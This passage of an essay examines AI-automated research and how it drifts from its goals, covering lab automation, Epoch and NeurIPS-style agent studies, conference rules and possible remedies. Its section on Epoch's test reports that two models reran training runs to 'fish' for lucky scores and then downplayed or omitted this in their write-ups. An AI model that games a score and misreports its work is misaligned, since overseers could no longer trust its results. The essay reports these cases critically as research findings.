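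The first premise is hard to deny, and the third is a version of Goodhart's law. The second describes a tendency, since people can also give an agent a goal in ordinary words. But training strengthens this tendency, because reinforcement learning is harder to use for work that can't be checked quickly and clearly, such as choosing a new research direction (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

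As part of its November 2026 tests, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. This weakness is worrying because people would need good evaluations to find out that a score no longer reflected the goal it was meant to measure. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that the abilities needed for AI research are becoming harder to measure.

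The fourth premise is too strong, because people can notice bad results without following the research. Drowsy patients, for example, would complain about the pill. Drift is hardest to notice when it leaves questions unasked. If the agents never studied night shifts, nobody would complain about the missing findings, because nobody would know what they were.

### How much of AI research AI now does

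AI companies have gone a long way toward automating their own research on building better AI. By October 2026, AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant acceleration of AI research from start to finish. In late November, however, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said that a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities was recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

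These statements can be reconciled, because AI can greatly speed up some steps of a project while others limit its overall speed. If writing code takes a fifth of a project's time and AI makes it ten times faster, the whole project goes only about 1.2 times as fast.

Other companies describe more automation. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the post-training of a smaller model, Luna, from a fairly vague prompt. It also reports that Anthropic says people make only a single-digit percentage of directional decisions. According to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. METR would not have been surprised by a speedup anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

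People inside a company may also see less of the work than they used to. According to Clark's *Automating AI Research* (2026), AI increasingly writes the tests and checks the code, as well as writing the code. A researcher who sees that a program has passed its tests may have read neither the program nor the tests.

Outsiders see much less of this research than the companies do. Anthropic gave METR unusual access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. That is a normal commercial reason, but the redactions mean the public has to take METR's conclusions largely on trust. OpenAI advertised Sol's work on Luna, but in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis,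 Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found no mention of it in the 81-page system card.

### Fishing for a better score

Epoch AI tested whether models could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published. The published method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, has a model learn from its own earlier mistakes. The two models tested, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, had never seen the paper describing it. Each had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips, no internet access, and instructions to beat a strong existing method. They had to come up with ideas, program them, run experiments and decide what to try next.

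*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading. Sol's method also made training much slower, and Epoch lowered the figure to 15% after adjusting for that. Even this small gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Owen's longer report (2026) gives a figure of 2% for Fable 5, and Owen and Bye conclude that Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

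Both models made their results look better by repeating nearly identical training runs and benefiting from lucky ones. For example, a method that is no better than the old one might have scores that vary by chance around the old method's score, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point. On average, a single run would show no gain, but the best of ten would be about 1.5 points ahead.

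In their written reasoning, both models recognised that this would falsely inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of a model in training). Its final write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also described the models' methods at length without making clear that these were unhelpful, borrowed, or both. Owen and Bye can't tell whether this was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherence.

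This is a small example of a score failing to measure progress toward its goal. The models seem to have understood the goal, since they had written down what was wrong with the reruns. The researchers caught the problem because they checked each result and read how the models had produced it. Someone who read only the write-ups could have concluded that AI had invented two useful training methods.

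Newer models did better but did not fully solve the task, even though their training data probably included the human method. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding that method, without crediting its source. Fable 5.1 tried to use the method but abandoned it after several failed experiments, so a lack of ideas was not the only obstacle. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) reports another test, in which five models fell below the target on 25 machine learning problems that required them to develop their own experiments and measures of success.

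### Two papers their reviewers rejected

Unlike Epoch, which could compare scores, Kirgis and colleagues tested research for which there was no agreed score. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the characters that language models can adopt and how to control them. The other was about detecting when new data no longer resemble the data that a certain kind of model has learned from. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and computing time for experiments. The people who had spent months on each question then reviewed the agent's paper on it.

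The reviewers rejected both papers, giving the first a 2 and the second a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including repairing rented computers that kept crashing, and the reviewers were impressed by how well the agents had covered earlier research. The agents' first ideas resembled the authors' own. But the agents tested those ideas on small or artificial data sets, dropped them too soon, and presented the failures as findings. Viet Nguyen, one of the reviewers, said it was "a huge leap" to go from a few failed signals to the claim that no signal could work.

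Kirgis and colleagues had told the agents to explore widely before settling on an approach. In the first project, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but stopped after about five. Both agents also left more than half of their budget for the model unspent.

The most relevant result here is how the agents handled criticism. They could ask another copy of the model to review their drafts, and in about fifteen rounds that reviewer never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the problems that the human reviewers later raised. The agents needed to start again with better data, but they mostly added caveats and narrowed their claims until they could call the paper honest. They also gave too much weight to an outside AI reviewer that was more lenient than the others. In effect, they replaced the goal of answering the question with the easier goal of not overclaiming.

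Two papers is a very small sample, and both reviewers had their own preferred approach and knew that AI had written the work. The researchers disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity, lacked judgment or got stuck on an early idea. When they repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, they saw nearly all the same faults. Nobody seems to have published a repeat with the leading models of late 2026, which might do much better.

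### More papers on fewer topics

In other sciences, people still direct most of the work but use AI for parts of it. In a 2024 article in *Nature*, the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett warned that this could lead scientists to produce more and understand less. They described several illusions of understanding. A scientist with a tool that predicts well may believe she can explain what it predicts. She may also believe she is exploring every plausible hypothesis when she is exploring only those the tool can test. She may also think the tool is objective, although it reflects its data and the people who built it.

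In the insomnia example, a model trained on laboratory recordings might predict sleep very well. Researchers could then come to see insomnia as a problem of brain waves and stop asking about noise, debt or working hours, even if all their findings were true.

Messeri and Crockett argued that this could happen but didn't measure how often it does. In the best measurement of part of it, published in *Nature* in 2026, Qianyue Hao, Fengli Xu, Yong Li and James Evans used a language model to identify which of about 41 million natural science papers relied on AI. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, and received almost five times as many citations. But the AI papers covered about a 5% narrower range of topics, and scientists engaged with one another's work 22% less. Research with AI tended to concentrate where data were plentiful.

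The first finding may partly reflect who adopts AI, since productive scientists with large teams may be quicker to try it. The narrowing is also modest, and most of the papers used older kinds of AI rather than language models. A narrower range could be an improvement if scientists were leaving unimportant topics, but the amount of data on a topic is a poor guide to its importance. There is little data on rare diseases because few people have them, and people who can't afford a doctor are often missing from medical records.

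The study gives some support to the worry about drift, because each scientist gained by using AI while the field studied a narrower range of topics. Even a careful reviewer could not detect this narrowing from any single paper.

### Papers whose authors may not understand them

Theoretical computer scientists have begun to deal with a related problem. *Explaining the New Policies*, from the organisers of STOC, a leading conference in the field, warns that AI has made it much easier for people to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding those problems or why anyone studies them. Such authors probably couldn't answer questions about their results or say what to study next.

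For its 2027 conference, STOC limits each author to five submissions and makes submissions public with the authors' names. Everyone, including reviewers, may use language models but must disclose it. Each paper also needs a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which a human author explains the work. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow reviewers to reject a paper because of a poor talk, without considering the paper's technical merits. A paper with a correct proof could therefore be rejected because no author can explain it. This rule makes sense only if the conference exists partly to help people understand things.

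The organisers call the rules experiments, and one has already had mixed success. The previous two conferences each drew about 800 submissions, and the organisers expected 1,200 to 1,600 this time, or perhaps many more without new rules. The STOC website lists 1,665 submissions. The 99 committee members could feasibly divide the videos equally and watch them all once, in about seven hours each, but reviewers don't have to watch them.

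A recorded talk is also a fairly weak test of understanding, because an author could rehearse an explanation written by a model and nobody could interrupt with a question. Ten minutes of live questions would probably reveal more, though arranging them for 1,665 papers would take a lot of work.

Other conferences require less. FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing, banned text generated by language models for 2026. For 2027 it allows such text if authors disclose it and take full responsibility for it (Jacobs, Gama and colleagues, 2026, *Preparing for FAccT 2027*). This makes authors accountable for errors, but doesn't ensure that anyone understands the paper well enough to find them.

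### Sound proofs, faster results and human failings

One correct reply to these worries is that a proof checked by a program such as Lean is sound whether or not anyone understands it. This is why the AI proofs of November 2026 are such strong results. In mathematics, people can stop following the steps and still be assured that they are right.

Mathematicians who use Lean, a program that checks proofs, still have to make sure that the statement proved is the one they meant. Someone who wanted to prove that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes might write a definition that accidentally counts 1 as a prime. Lean could then approve a flawless proof of an easier claim. Mathematicians also want more than a list of true statements. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (Zhu, Lu and Ding, 2026) recounts that after OpenAI released a collection of AI-written mathematics in October 2026,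 the Association for Human Mathematics called for a "vision of science that centers human understanding". If understanding is one of the goals, a correct proof that nobody understands achieves only part of what people wanted. Most research has no equivalent of Lean, so no program can certify, for example, that a sleeping pill makes people's lives better.

Others reply that speed is itself a social good. If a treatment would save 1,000 lives a year, waiting six months until people can follow the research behind it would mean about 500 more deaths. Doctors have never insisted on such understanding. They could see that aspirin relieved pain, and they prescribed it for some 70 years before anyone explained how it worked.

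This is a good argument for using results that have passed a test of what people care about, but it is less convincing about which research to do. Suppose the health ministry's research on pills and its research on night shifts each produce ten useful results a year, and AI triples the output of the pill research only. Society gains 20 results a year and loses nothing, unless the ministry then moves money from night shifts to pills because the pill research produces more results. Faster research is therefore compatible with social goals, as long as funders don't treat the speed of a line of research as a measure of its importance. The *Nature* study suggests that scientists are already moving towards the topics where AI helps most, though only slightly.

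The third reply is that research run by people also loses sight of what society wants. Scientists chase publications and grants, and some repeat an experiment until chance gives them a good result, much as Fable 5 did. In 2015 Sally Crowe and colleagues compared the treatments that British patients and clinicians most wanted studied with those in registered trials. Drugs made up fewer than a fifth of the treatments patients and clinicians chose, but more than four-fifths of those in commercial trials. Human review is also unreliable. The NeurIPS conference ran two experiments in which two committees judged the same papers, and found that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if it had repeated the process.

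Critics of automated research should therefore compare it with research as people do it now, and nobody has measured which drifts further from what society wants. Automation has an advantage because agents leave detailed logs. Epoch's researchers could read Fable 5's remark about fishing, whereas a scientist who quietly repeats an experiment leaves no such record. But a laboratory run by people has students and technicians who may object to the work or become curious about something else. If thousands of agents run on the same few models, they are likely to overlook the same things. The logs are also useful only if someone reads them, and there will soon be far more than people can read.

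### Keeping research tied to its goals

The simplest remedy is for people to keep choosing the questions. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes an agent that was given a research area in one or two sentences, then chose its own questions and wrote five papers without further help. AI reviewers rated the papers' novelty and generality low, though nobody compared those ratings with human ones. The kind of research the agent did changed with those one or two sentences, so even a little human input can have a large effect. Counting decisions, as Anthropic did, can mislead because a person who makes 5% of the decisions may still determine what the research is for, depending on which decisions they are.

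But choosing the question is not enough. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, people set both questions and the agents still failed to answer them. People also choose better questions when they know what earlier research found and where it got stuck. If they stop following the research, they will gradually lose that knowledge and may end up choosing from a list that an AI system wrote.

A second remedy is to require an explanation with each result. Zhu and colleagues propose designing AI systems with human understanding as a goal in its own right, even when people no longer need it to catch errors. They argue that people would still need understanding to decide what they want, act well, govern themselves together and satisfy their curiosity. Not everyone would have to understand everything. A materials scientist and a community representative, for example, need to know different things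 about a new energy technology. A community can understand something collectively if its members know different parts of it and can find one another.

Zhu and colleagues also distinguish whether evidence supports an explanation from whether people understand it. An explanation can be clear and satisfying but false, as Claude's account of how it added two numbers was. A reader who finds an explanation clear may still not understand it. Zhu and colleagues cite one study in which people performed worse on their own after unrestricted help from AI, and another in which a structured AI tutor helped people learn. Before the agents run the next experiment, the ministry could test its staff's understanding by asking them to predict what would happen if the patients were older. Zhu and colleagues have tried their proposal only on two imaginary cases, so its benefits and drawbacks are unknown.

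Asking the public for its priorities might reveal that nobody had studied night shifts, which explanations wouldn't. In Britain, the James Lind Alliance brings patients, carers and clinicians together to agree on which unanswered medical questions matter most. Patients with insomnia would probably mention daytime drowsiness, and the ministry could then include it in the measure of success before any agent starts work. This remedy deals most directly with the first premise of the argument, because it gives the people the research is meant to serve a say in choosing the question and defining success. It is weaker for research that companies pay for, since they can ignore the public's priorities. People also can't ask for discoveries they have never imagined, so a funder should keep some money for questions the public didn't choose.

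The last remedy is to release results or new models more slowly, so that people have time to examine them. This helps only if they use the time. If a field can properly examine 800 papers a year but produces 1,665, it will have 865 unexamined papers after one year and 1,730 after two, however long it delays publication. To keep up, it would need more reviewers, better tools for checking, or fewer papers. Delay also causes deaths when the result is a life-saving treatment.

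A company that slows down alone may lose to competitors. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* points out that companies could gain a decisive advantage by automating AI research first, which gives them strong incentives to remove people from the research. Slower release would therefore probably require rules that bind every company. Slowing down makes most sense for results that are hard to reverse, such as a model that will help to train its successors. For a sleeping pill, the ministry would do better to ask patients what they want from it and then test whether they get it.
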